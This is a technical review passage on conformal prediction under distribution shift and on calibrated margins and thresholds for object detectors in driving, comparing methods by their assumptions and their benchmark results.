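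The team needs the class frequencies near the school, but counting the classifier's outputs gives a biased estimate if the classifier confuses some classes. Calibrating each class separately, which Vovk tested on spam, works for any mix of classes, so the team doesn't need the frequencies. Both methods fail in fog because pedestrians in fog look different from those in the calibration set.

### A bound on the lost coverage

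The weighted methods so far require a known kind of shift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that holds for any shift. The user chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data, for instance a lower weight for older cases, and takes the weighted quantile with a weight of 1 for the new case. Then

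coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R, Rⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

R is the list of all n+1 errors, and Rⁱ is the same list with the new case and calibration case i swapped. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the data are exchangeable, a swap does not change the distribution of the list, so every distance is 0 and the full guarantee holds for any choice of weights.

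The bound can be far below the actual coverage. For independent cases, Barber and colleagues show that each swap distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the old and the new case. Moving from 10% to 50% fog gives d = 0.4, so with equal weights the bound allows for a loss of 64 percentage points and guarantees only 26% coverage, when actual coverage is 78%.

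Comparing only the errors, rather than the whole images, gives a better result. Coverage is 93% in clear weather and 63% in fog, so the two error distributions are at least 0.3 apart. If they are exactly 0.3 apart, then d = 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the bound guarantees about 67%. But this calculation requires the distribution of errors in the new conditions, and estimating that distribution requires true distances from those conditions. A team with enough true distances can measure coverage directly or recalibrate.

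The bound on coverage loss can seldom be computed for a deployed system. Barber and colleagues suggest using it with qualitative knowledge, such as an expectation that conditions will drift slowly. If the weights shrink by a factor ρ with each step into the past and the distribution moves by at most ε per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, that is 2 percentage points. If the distribution changed suddenly k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With the same ρ, that is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

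In simulations with two sudden changes and a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.5% of cases. The version that gives older cases less weight (ρ = 0.99) covered 88.4%, but the average interval width rose from 5.99 to 6.83. When the regression model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage reached 90.6% and the width fell to 4.13, so the narrower intervals came mostly from the better model. The method needs a steady supply of recent labelled cases, and it limits how high the coverage target can be. With ρ = 0.99, the weights on old cases add up to at most 99, while the new case has a weight of 1. The new case therefore always has at least 1% of the total weight, and any target above 99% gives infinite intervals.

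The loss in the bound is also additive, which matters for safety. A permitted loss of one percentage point raises a miss rate of 10% to 11%, but raises one of 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000.

### Adjusting the margin after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no attempt to describe the shift. Their method widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a hit. It replaces the fixed level α with a working level α_t, which changes after every prediction according to

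α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and the paper's value of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the level stays constant on average only when the miss rate is 10%.

For any sequence of data, the miss rate over the first T predictions differs from α by at most

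(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof is short. If α_t falls below 0, the method outputs every possible answer, so the next prediction cannot miss and α_t rises. If α_t goes above 1, the method outputs nothing, so the next prediction misses and α_t falls. α_t therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change is γ times the sum of the differences α − err_t, so that sum is bounded too, and the average difference shrinks towards zero.

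With a starting level of α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions, it permits a miss rate of up to 28.1%. After 10,000, the rate must be between about 8.2% and 11.8%. A camera that estimates ten distances a second takes 17 minutes to make 10,000 predictions. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the intervals erratic. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row push the level from 0.1 to below zero and make the next interval infinite.

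Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, where the true value becomes known every day. In perception, the true distance to a pedestrian may become known much later, after someone has labelled the recording, or never. Until then, err_t cannot be computed and the update cannot run. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how past errors determine the intervals but keeps the update rule, so it has the same long-run guarantee and need for labels.

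If labels arrive even a minute late, the camera makes 600 estimates before the first correction. At the 63% coverage of the fog example, about 222 of them would miss the true value. A car might obtain some labels automatically, for instance from a laser scanner or from a closer view of the same pedestrian a few seconds later. The guarantee then covers only the cases with labels, and pedestrians who come close to the car may be easier to measure than those who stay far away.

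A guarantee on long-run average coverage also allows many misses in a row. From a level of 0.1 with γ = 0.005, the method can miss 23 times in a row before the interval becomes infinite. At ten estimates a second, those misses last 2.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 32 m. After a long easy stretch the level may have risen to 0.3, and the method can then miss 67 times in a row. A method that gave an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would also have exactly 90% coverage.

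*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) improves on this with bounds that cover shorter periods and do not require the user to know the size of the shift. These bounds apply to local coverage only under the assumption that the miss rate changes smoothly with the working level. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) argue that adaptive methods' guarantees, which hold on average over time, do not ensure safety at each moment, so they build their motion planner on robust conformal prediction.

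### Wider sets for every shift within a limit

Robust conformal prediction sets the margin before deployment and makes it wide enough for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measures this distance with an f-divergence, which averages a function f of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcome. Different choices of f give different distances, including total variation.

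If the error distribution shifts by at most ε in total variation, the probability of any event changes by at most ε. A margin that covers a share β of errors under the old distribution therefore covers at least max(0, β − ε) under the new one. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives this bound in closed form. To guarantee coverage of 1 − α after the shift, the team calibrates for 1 − α + ε.

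For the 19 pedestrians in the first section, the ordinary 90% margin was 3.2 m. Allowing for ε = 0.05 means calibrating for 95%, which raises the margin to 5.6 m, the largest of the 19 errors. At ε = 0.1, the team would have to calibrate for 100%, and the margin would be infinite however many examples they had. This is because a change within that limit could make a tenth of all errors arbitrarily large, and no finite margin would then be guaranteed to cover 90% of cases.

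Moving to the coastal town shifts the error distribution by at least 0.12, which is already enough to make the robust method's 90% interval infinite. Weighting gives a finite margin for the same shift because it uses the fact that the extra cases are foggy, whereas the robust method has to allow for every shift of that size.

Rahaman and colleagues use the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which can describe the expected change more closely because it separates small changes to all errors from arbitrary changes to a few. For example, if every error may grow by up to 0.5 m and 2% of cases may change without limit, calibrating for 92% coverage and adding 0.5 m to the margin is enough to maintain 90% coverage.

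Treating different kinds of shift separately also gives smaller prediction sets. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out that the method of Cauchois and colleagues does not distinguish between a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between input and answer. In the fog example, the team could use images from the new town to correct for the amount of fog, and keep a small allowance for changes that images alone cannot reveal.

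The team still has to choose the limit, and the calibration data contain no information about future conditions. If the team allows for a shift of 0.05 and the errors shift by 0.12, coverage can fall to 83%. Cauchois and colleagues propose ways to estimate how much shift to expect, but an estimate from past changes helps only if future changes resemble them. Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the necessary allowance small. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or road visibility, determines how the environment changes, and they train a generative model to produce calibration data for its current value. The robust margin then only has to cover the difference between generated and real data. The team must also choose a limit for that difference, which may be large in conditions the model wasn't trained on.

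### A few labels from the new conditions

If the team can label some images in the coastal town, it no longer needs to know how the town differs from the calibration drives. It can run ordinary split conformal prediction using only the new labels, even if the old detector performs poorly there. But with few labels, actual coverage varies widely around the target, and the detector can still fail on some kinds of image even when average coverage is on target.

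Zhou, Fathony and colleagues address the second problem in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026). They divide the new labelled cases into two parts and use the first to train an audit model, which estimates the probability that the old classifier's answer is correct for a given input. Judging the old model is easier than retraining it, and the audit model can use the old model's outputs.

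With two classes, the audit changes the class probabilities directly. If the old classifier gives a foggy shape a 95% probability of being a pedestrian, but the audit model estimates that the classifier is right on only 60% of such images, the probabilities become 60% for pedestrian and 40% for the other class. The prediction set is then more likely to contain both labels. The usual conformal calibration is applied to these corrected probabilities, using the second part of the new data. Because the cases in that part are exchangeable with future cases from the same conditions, marginal coverage is at least 1 − α even if the audit model is poor.

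Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that calibrates for groups of inputs with high or low estimated reliability. Coverage is then at least 1 − α within the groups that the audit model forms. For the groups that a perfect audit model would form, the guarantee is lower by

(1 + α) × P(audit model assigns the wrong group) / P(group).

If the truly unreliable inputs make up 20% of cases and the audit model puts 5% of all cases in the wrong group, the reduction is 1.1 × 0.05/0.2 = 27.5 percentage points. A 90% target then guarantees only 62.5% coverage. The guarantee is weakest for small groups, which are also the hardest to learn from a few labels.

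Dividing the labels also makes actual coverage vary more, because fewer cases are left for calibration. Conditions have to stay as they were when the team collected the labels, so the audit is better suited to a permanent move to a new town than to a fog bank that arrives and clears within an hour.

### What each method assumes and guarantees

| Method | What the user must know | What the theory guarantees |
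|---|---|---|
| Separate margins for each group | The group of each case, with enough calibration cases from every group and no change within groups | Coverage of 1 − α in each group, whatever the mix |
| Weights for covariate shift | The true likelihood ratio, with no deployment input that was impossible in calibration and no change in the relation between input and answer | Coverage of 1 − α on average over the new mix of inputs |
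| Weights for label shift | The class frequencies in calibration and deployment, with no change in how each class looks | Coverage of 1 − α on average over the new mix of classes |
| Limits on uncertain weights | A lower and an upper limit for each weight, with a stated confidence that they contain the true weights | A band that contains a calibrated distribution with the same confidence |
| Weights fixed in advance | Nothing for the bound to hold, but the distances between error distributions to compute it | Coverage of 1 − α minus a weighted sum of total variation distances |
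| Adaptive conformal inference | The true answer after each prediction | A miss rate that approaches α in the long run, with no protection against runs of misses |
| Robust conformal prediction | An upper limit on the size of the shift | Coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution within the limit, often with very wide sets |
| Audited conformal prediction | A small labelled sample from the new conditions, which must then stay the same | Coverage of 1 − α on average over the new conditions, and less for truly unreliable inputs if the audit model errs |

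## Benchmark experiments on margins around detected objects

An object detector marks each object it finds with a bounding box, a rectangle defined by the pixel positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges. Conformal prediction can put a margin around each edge, as it can around a distance, but a planner steering past a pedestrian needs all four true edges to fall within their margins at once.

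If each of a box's four edges lies within its margin for 90% of pedestrians, the share of boxes with all four edges within their margins depends on how the misses overlap. That share is 90% if the misses always fall on the same pedestrians, about 66% (0.9⁴) if the misses are independent, and 60% if no pedestrian has more than one missed edge, because the four 10% miss rates then add up.

### Matching predictions to true objects

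A street scene may contain seven labelled pedestrians and nine predicted boxes, so predictions have to be matched to pedestrians before anyone can compute an error. Timans and colleagues use Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between two lists, and accept a pair of boxes only if their intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

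This rule limits the errors that can enter the calibration set. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but d pixels too far to the right, the IoU is (40 − d)/(40 + d). A shift of 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.6, so the boxes match, but a shift of 15 pixels gives 0.45, so the pedestrian counts as undetected and the error is left out. With the threshold at 0.5, the calibration set excludes any sideways shift of more than 13.3 pixels for such a box. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would lower that limit to 5.7 pixels, and the margins would shrink even though the detector had not improved. Margins from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same matching rule.

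The guarantee also depends on the matching rule, because it applies only to true objects that the detector found and placed well enough to match. Nobody can check this on the road, where the true boxes are unknown. All the guarantees in these experiments cover only detected objects, since a pedestrian without a predicted box has no edges to widen. Timans and colleagues also discard every prediction with a confidence score below 0.5, so the choice of threshold affects which objects count as detected.

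Matching predicted boxes to true boxes by position can conflict with matching them by class. Andéol and colleagues evaluate the label of the predicted box nearest to the true one, even if a box farther away has the correct label.

### Margins for four edges at once

*Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees* (De Grancey, Adam and colleagues, 2022) applied conformal prediction to the boxes of a pedestrian detector. Its guarantee concerns an outer box meant to contain the whole true box. The researchers worked at Thales, Renault, Continental and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry. The later experiments build on their work.

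The experiments compared three variants. The coordinate-wise variant calibrates each edge separately, the box-wise variant treats each box as a unit, and the image-wise variant treats the whole image as a unit. According to Ries and colleagues, the researchers concluded that the coordinate-wise and box-wise variants suit pedestrians better. One possible reason is that the image-wise variant needs much wider margins when an image contains many pedestrians. If there are ten and the misses are independent, covering all ten in 90% of images requires about 99% coverage for each pedestrian.

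For an outer box, only errors in one direction matter. If the predicted left edge is at pixel 200 and the true one is at pixel 194, the pedestrian sticks out by 6 pixels and the error is +6. If the true edge is at pixel 205, the error is −5 and the box still covers that side of the pedestrian. Calibrating on these signed errors gives one-sided margins, which push each edge outwards. Two-sided margins use the absolute error and produce an outer and an inner box, with the true edges between them. Timans and colleagues suggest the outer box for avoiding collisions and the inner one for a robot grasping an object. Two-sided margins are harder to satisfy because a predicted box that is too large also counts as a miss.

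The simplest way to cover all four edges is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each edge a quarter of the tolerated miss rate. For 90% coverage of whole boxes, each edge is allowed a miss rate of α/4 = 0.025. The chance that at least one edge misses is then at most 10%, however the errors are related. With 1,000 calibration boxes, each margin is the 976th smallest error for its edge, compared with the 901st without the correction. The smallest usable calibration set grows from nine boxes to 39.

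*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives two versions of these outer margins. The additive version moves an edge by a fixed number of pixels. The multiplicative version moves it by a fraction of the predicted width or height. For example, a fraction of 0.1 adds 5 pixels on each side of a box 50 pixels wide and 50 pixels on each side of a box 500 pixels wide.

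The same paper also describes a score that avoids the division by four. A box's score is the largest of its four errors, so each box has a single number, the ranking proof applies directly, and the 901st smallest score is enough. However, all four edges then share one margin. If the left and right edges are often off by 30 pixels and the top and bottom rarely by more than 5, the top and bottom still get a margin of around 30 pixels.

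Timans and colleagues use a correction called max-rank, which compares ranks instead of pixels:

1. Replace each calibration error by its rank among the errors for the same edge, from 1 for the smallest to 1,000 for the largest.
2. Keep the worst of the four ranks for each box.
3. Sort these worst ranks and take the 901st.
4. If that rank is, say, 960, set the margin of each edge to its own 960th smallest error.

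The saving depends on how closely the four errors are linked. If a box that is bad on one edge is equally bad on the others, the selected rank is about 901. If the errors are independent, it is about 974, almost the same as with the Bonferroni correction.

Timans and colleagues state that max-rank preserves the coverage guarantee. This seems too strong for small calibration sets if the ranks come from the calibration boxes alone. With 19 boxes and a 95% target, max-rank uses the largest of the boxes' worst ranks across their four edges. This is always 19, so each margin is the largest calibration error for its edge. A new box has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding each margin. If the misses on the four edges never coincide, they total 20%, and coverage is 80% instead of 95%. The Bonferroni correction needs at least 79 boxes for this target, so with 19 it would return infinite margins. The shortfall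 in max-rank's coverage approaches zero as the calibration set grows.

Mukama (2024), in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, estimates a copula, a function that describes how the errors on the four edges vary together. He reports smaller regions on popular benchmarks and says the method works well when some edges have much larger errors than others. Ries and colleagues object that having to estimate the copula from the calibration data adds complexity and may make the margins more sensitive to distribution shift.

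### Comparison with uncalibrated uncertainty estimates

Timans and colleagues compared conformal margins with two common ways of estimating a detector's uncertainty. A deep ensemble runs several networks, five in this test, and uses their disagreement to estimate error. Gaussian YOLO is a detector that outputs a variance for each box edge. The test used COCO photographs and a coverage target of 90% for whole boxes.

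With two-sided intervals, the ensemble covered 21% of boxes and Gaussian YOLO covered 8%. Conformal margins based on the absolute error covered 88% or 89%, depending on the detector. The gap was smaller for outer boxes. The ensemble covered 49% of these, Gaussian YOLO 35%, and the conformal margins again 88% or 89%.

The two-sided figures are very low partly because all four edges of a box must be covered at once. If all edges were covered equally often and independently, 21% for boxes would correspond to about 68% for each edge, and 8% to about 53%. The uncalibrated intervals were also far narrower, averaging 12.3 pixels for the ensemble and 7.0 pixels for Gaussian YOLO, while the conformal intervals were between 41.9 and 61.7 pixels wide. An interval of 55 pixels, the average for the detector Faster R-CNN, allows a margin of about 28 pixels on either side of an edge, which leaves no inner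 box for an object 30 pixels wide.

The four detectors tested differed much more in interval width than in coverage. Sparse R-CNN had the narrowest intervals and YOLOv3 had the widest, about 47% wider than Sparse R-CNN's, but their coverage differed by only one percentage point. A better detector therefore gave tighter boxes at nearly the same coverage, as the theory predicts.

Coverage of 88% is slightly below the target, and an unlucky calibration set cannot explain the shortfall because the figures are averages over 100 random splits. The small-sample gap in max-rank may partly explain it. The COCO images contained only 283 buses and 314 bicycles, only half of the images were used for calibration, and undetected objects were excluded. Timans and colleagues also report that coverage met the target more clearly as the calibration sets grew. The methods from the 2023 paper, with either the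 Bonferroni correction or the largest error as the score, covered 90% to 92% with slightly wider outer boxes.

### Coverage of small and large objects

A fixed margin in pixels is the same size for a distant cyclist and a nearby bus. Timans and colleagues therefore tested two scores that adapt to the object. One divides the error by the disagreement among five detectors. The other uses conformalized quantile regression, with extra outputs trained to predict a low and a high value for each edge. They compared both with the fixed-margin score on COCO and on two driving data sets, Cityscapes and BDD100k. The detectors were trained on COCO and not on the driving images, but calibration used images from each data set.

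The table gives their results with the Bonferroni correction. Small objects have a box area of at most 32 × 32 pixels, and large objects have a box area of more than 96 × 96 pixels. Cityscapes had too few small objects for a separate result.

| Data set | Score | All boxes | Small | Medium | Large | Average width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Absolute error | 94.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 86.0% | 102.7 |
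| COCO | Scaled by ensemble | 93.6% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 94.2% | 90.9 |
| COCO | Quantile regression | 93.7% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 87.6% | 90.8 |
| Cityscapes | Absolute error | 92.8% | – | 97.8% | 87.9% | 84.8 |
| Cityscapes | Scaled by ensemble | 92.3% | – | 92.1% | 92.4% | 102.2 |
| Cityscapes | Quantile regression | 92.4% | – | 95.5% | 89.1% | 82.5 |
| BDD100k | Absolute error | 91.3% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 76.6% | 51.5 |
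| BDD100k | Scaled by ensemble | 90.8% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 63.7 |
| BDD100k | Quantile regression | 90.9% | 97.8% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 51.8 |

Every method met the 90% target on average, but on BDD100k the fixed margin covered only 76.6% of large objects. Objects that look large in a driving image are often close to the car, so the misses are concentrated among objects that leave the least time to react. Small objects had almost no misses because their margins were far wider than necessary. On COCO, the fixed interval of 102.7 pixels turns an object 30 pixels wide into an outer box about 133 pixels wide.

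Scaling by the ensemble distributed the misses much more evenly. It made the intervals 24% wider on BDD100k and 21% wider on Cityscapes, but 11% narrower on COCO. It requires running five detectors on every image. Quantile regression needs only one detector, but on BDD100k it raised coverage of large objects by just 3.4 percentage points.

Timans and colleagues point out that the better balance is an empirical result, not a guarantee, because they calibrated by class rather than size. A team that needs a guarantee for large objects could group the calibration boxes by predicted size, which, unlike the true size, is known at prediction time. That would divide the data further, and the rarer classes in COCO already have few boxes.

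The table also indicates how much a better correction than Bonferroni could narrow the margins. If the errors on the four edges were independent, Bonferroni would give coverage of 0.975⁴, or about 90.4%. On BDD100k, where the calibration sets were largest, the fixed margin covered 91.3%, so a better correction could have gained little. On COCO, coverage was four percentage points above the target, and Timans and colleagues found the benefit of max-rank particularly visible on COCO and Cityscapes.

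### When the class is uncertain

With separate margins for each class, a bus that the detector mistakes for a car gets the margins for cars. The two-step method of Timans and colleagues guards against this by building a label set with 99% coverage, then giving each edge the widest margin of any class in the set. If the set is {car, bus} and the margin for the left edge is 20 pixels for cars and 35 for buses, the left edge gets 35 pixels.

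The label sets need a separate threshold for each class. Otherwise they might leave out "bus" for a large share of buses, and the box guarantee for buses would fail.

Timans and colleagues compared this method with simpler ways of choosing the labels. The most probable label alone missed the true class too often on all three data sets, and box coverage tended to fall short on the larger ones. Using every class kept coverage high but made the boxes very wide. The calibrated label sets met both targets with no more than four labels on average. Boxes were usually covered more often than required because each edge used the widest margin.

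Another simple rule adds labels until their probabilities sum to 99%. It met the target for boxes, but its label sets contained the true class less often than intended. When Timans and colleagues distorted the detector's probabilities to make it more overconfident, these sets missed the true class more often. When they made the detector underconfident, the sets grew towards all 80 classes. The calibrated sets kept their coverage in both cases, but became larger when the distortion was severe.

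The combined guarantee of 89.1% for label and box is the product of the two rates, which assumes that label misses and box misses are independent. Calibrating labels and boxes separately does not make the misses independent, because a half-hidden bus is harder both to classify and to outline. Ries and colleagues raise this objection to Timans and colleagues, who argue that two separate conformal procedures make the two kinds of coverage conditionally independent. Ries and colleagues assume only that the two kinds of coverage are not negatively correlated, which makes the product a lower bound. They consider this assumption likely to hold but did not measure the correlation.

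A bound that needs neither assumption is almost as high. If the label set misses at most 1% of objects and the box margins miss at most 10%, at least one of them fails for at most 11% of objects, so both succeed for at least 89%. This also holds for the boxes the system outputs, because the widest margin is at least as wide as the true class's margin whenever the label set contains that class. The disputed assumption raises the bound by only 0.1 percentage points here. It would matter more at high miss rates: if each step missed at most 20% of objects, multiplying the success rates would give 64%, compared with 60% without the assumptions.

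### Margins scaled by learned noise

Ries and colleagues avoided the extra computation of an ensemble by using the noise variance that a single detector, EfficientDet, learns for each box edge. In earlier work with other researchers, co-author Kassem Sbeyti had found that this learned noise is related to occlusion, distance and image quality. Ries and colleagues compared fixed margins with margins scaled by the learned noise on three driving data sets: KITTI, BDD (the same as BDD100k) and CODA, which contains unusual road situations.

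The experiments used two measures of quality besides coverage. The first is the intersection over union (IoU) of the outer box and the true box. An outer box that contains the true box and has an IoU of 43% covers about 2.3 times the true box's area. The second is the interval score, which adds the widths of the four intervals and a penalty for misses. At α = 0.1, the penalty is 20 pixels for every pixel by which a true edge lies outside its interval. Lower interval scores are better, but they are comparable only within a data set because they depend on the number and size of the boxes.

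| Data set | Margin | Whole boxes covered | IoU | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Fixed | 75% | 75.0% | 130,529 |
| KITTI | Scaled by learned noise | 72% | 80.4% | 106,572 |
| BDD | Fixed | 74% | 43.2% | 5,154,395 |
| BDD | Scaled by learned noise | 72% | 46.2% | 4,732,494 |
| CODA | Fixed | 72% | 44.8% | 1,731,316 |
| CODA | Scaled by learned noise | 70% | 50.6% | 1,539,478 |

The coverage figures look low for α = 0.1 because Ries and colleagues applied this miss rate to each edge. The guarantee for a whole box is therefore only 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60%. Measured coverage was between 69% and 77% in all their experiments at this level, so the guarantee held, but 23% to 31% of detected objects had at least one edge outside its interval. Guaranteeing 90% for whole boxes would require α = 0.025 for each edge and wider margins.

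Scaled margins gave tighter boxes on all three data sets, but the share of boxes they covered was two or three percentage points lower. Both methods aim to miss each edge 10% of the time, or about 40 edges per 100 boxes. On KITTI, these misses fell on 25 boxes with fixed margins and 28 with scaled margins, probably because fixed margins miss several edges of the same large or difficult object, while scaled margins distribute the misses more evenly.

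A further test on KITTI suggests that the tighter boxes in the table are mostly not a result of lower coverage. The test used α = 0.05 for each edge, which guarantees 80% coverage for whole boxes, and chose margins from a set of possible classes, as in the method of Timans and colleagues. Fixed and scaled margins both covered 88% of boxes, but scaling raised the IoU from 59.0% to 70.2% and lowered the interval score by 39%.

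Adjusting the learned noise to match measured errors before the conformal step brought a smaller gain. The most detailed version, with a separate adjustment for each edge and class, lowered the interval score on KITTI from 106,572 to 98,261. Its coverage was 71% on KITTI and BDD and 69% on CODA. Ries and colleagues report that the differences between fixed and scaled margins are statistically significant, but they treat 100 random splits of the same data as independent trials, which overstates the certainty.

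Fixed margins performed worse when they allowed for uncertainty about the class. At α = 0.1 on KITTI, using the widest margin for any class in the label set raised their interval score by 13.3% compared with a single margin for all classes, while the score of the scaled margins fell by 3.3%. The label sets contained 1.77 classes on average, although the detector classified more than 99% of objects correctly. Ries and colleagues did not test the method on BDD or CODA, where mistaken classes would probably matter most. They expected less certain classification on those data sets to produce larger label sets and overly wide boxes.

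### What the CODA test changed

Ries and colleagues tested a BDD-trained detector on CODA and describe the experiment as an evaluation under distribution shift. However, they randomly split every data set into 80% for calibration and 20% for evaluation, so they calibrated the CODA margins on CODA boxes. The shift was therefore between the detector's training data and CODA, not between the calibration and evaluation data.

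The ordinary guarantee applies under these conditions, and coverage of 69% to 72% against a guaranteed 60% is what the theory predicts. This result gives little information about how margins calibrated on ordinary roads would perform when a car meets an unusual scene. The setup did not violate exchangeability in this way, although Ries and colleagues write that the CODA results illustrate the consequences of violating it. To test that case, they would have had to calibrate on BDD and apply the margins to CODA without recalibrating.

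The experiment provides evidence about a detector outside its training conditions. Ries and colleagues counted how many poorly placed predictions became useful after calibration, meaning that the outer box contained the whole object. The share was noticeably lower on CODA than on KITTI and BDD, so widening the boxes did not fully compensate for a weaker detector.

The paper's results section describes scaling as particularly beneficial in unfamiliar scenes, but its limitations section describes the benefits there as less pronounced. Scaling by the unadjusted noise raised the IoU by 5.7 percentage points on CODA, the unfamiliar data set, compared with 5.4 on KITTI and 3.0 on BDD. It lowered the interval score by 11.1% on CODA, compared with 18.4% on KITTI and 8.2% on BDD. Because the experiment has one unfamiliar data set and the two familiar ones differ this much from each other, it cannot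 separate the effect of unfamiliar scenes from other differences between the data sets.

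## Benchmark experiments on missed objects and complete detector outputs

The margins in the previous section apply only to objects that the detector found. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and its widened boxes contain 90% of those, box coverage is 90%, but only 72% of all pedestrians are inside a box. The 20% that the detector missed have no box, so a planner that relies on boxes would treat the space they occupy as free road.

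A detector's raw output contains boxes for many of the objects that its final output misses. The detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects, removes near-duplicates, and then deletes every box whose confidence score is below a threshold. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) ran the detector YOLOv8x on COCO photographs and dropped only boxes scoring below 0.001, which left an average of 50.8 boxes per image. A threshold of 0.5 would delete most of these, including some that mark real objects. A lower threshold recovers some of those objects but produces more false alarms.

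### Calibrating the confidence threshold

Conformal risk control can set this threshold. For each calibration image, Taylor and colleagues compute the share of true objects without a matching box above the threshold. Suppose an image shows four pedestrians whose matching boxes score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 misses half of them, 0.25 misses a quarter and 0.01 misses none. Lowering the threshold can't increase this share, so the method applies directly. It picks the highest threshold that keeps the average share of missed objects within the chosen limit.

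If a detector proposes no adequate box for an object, no threshold can recover it. In Taylor and colleagues' driving images, the detector proposed no adequate box for 11% to 18% of objects, even with the score limit at 0.001. It therefore could not meet a budget of 5% missed objects, however many calibration images they had.

The guarantee also covers only the kinds of object in the calibration set. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that adds boxes in order of confidence until they cover enough of the true objects. The experiment leaves out objects that occupy less than 0.1% of the image. In a 640 by 480 pixel image, that excludes a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 25 high.

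Some applications need only an alarm for the whole image. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls how often such an alarm misses a fire. This is easier than finding every object, because an alarm can be correct even if the detector misses some of the flames.

### The price in false alarms

Taylor and colleagues allowed 20% of objects to be missed and calibrated a separate threshold for each kind of weather or light. On DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, sand and snow, the detector missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, on BDD100K, meeting the same limit produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The miss guarantee held in both cases, but a car could hardly base its braking on the night detections with so many false alarms.

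The number of false alarms at a given miss limit also depends on which labels count as true. In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) calibrated the score threshold of a detector for lung nodules in CT scans. According to Taylor and colleagues, a 10% limit on misses led to 2.25 false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three readers had marked, but 118 on a set with low agreement between readers. A likely reason is that disputed nodules receive low scores, so the threshold has to be low enough to admit many harmless spots as well.

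Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user set the price instead. The user decides how many false alarms, r, are acceptable to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of marking a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p expected false alarms, while deleting it costs the equivalent of r × p. Keeping it is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ 1/(1 + r).

With r = 10, the system keeps every box that has at least a 9.1% chance of being real. This requires accurate probabilities, which a separate model estimates from the detector's outputs. The model was trained on BDD100K, and it underestimated the probabilities near the 9.1% cut-off in DAWN's fog images, where 17% of those boxes were real. The rule does not guarantee a miss rate, but Taylor and colleagues plan to add a guarantee by calibrating a minimum value of r.

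### Sequential Conformal Risk Control

A complete detector output needs three settings: a confidence threshold, a box margin and a cut-off for the label sets. Andéol and colleagues calibrate all three with Sequential Conformal Risk Control (SeqCRC):

1. Run the detector on the calibration images and remove near-duplicate boxes.
2. Find the highest confidence threshold that keeps the average loss for missing boxes within a budget α_cnf.
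3. Match every true object to the nearest remaining box, according to a chosen measure of distance.
4. Find the smallest margin that keeps the average location loss within α_loc. Separately, find the smallest label sets that keep the average label loss within α_cls.
5. On a new image, apply the threshold, widen the remaining boxes and give each one its label set.

The margin and the label sets do not depend on each other, so the fourth step can calibrate them in parallel. Both depend on the threshold, which determines which boxes are available for matching.

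This dependence creates a statistical problem because the proof of conformal risk control treats the new image exactly like the calibration images, but the threshold has already been fitted only to the calibration images. Using separate images for the second and fourth steps would solve the problem but leave less data for each. SeqCRC instead uses all the images for both steps and computes the threshold twice.

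The first calculation assumes the worst possible loss for the new image, and the second assumes no loss. With 2,500 calibration images, a budget of 2% and a maximum loss of 1, the average calibration loss can be at most 1.96% in the first calculation and 2.00% in the second. With 100 images, the limits are 1.02% and 2.02%. The threshold from the first calculation is therefore never higher than the threshold from the second, so it keeps at least as many boxes.

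SeqCRC applies the lower threshold to new images but calibrates the margin and label sets with the higher one. The justification again uses a hypothetical analyst who also knows the new image's losses, and whose threshold would lie between the two. Calibrating with the higher threshold leaves fewer boxes to match, so the margin is at least as wide as the analyst's. The new image then gets at least as many boxes, and margins at least as wide, as under the analyst's settings, so its loss is no higher. As before, the expected loss under the analyst's settings is within the budget, so the expected loss under SeqCRC is too. The same argument applies to the label sets.

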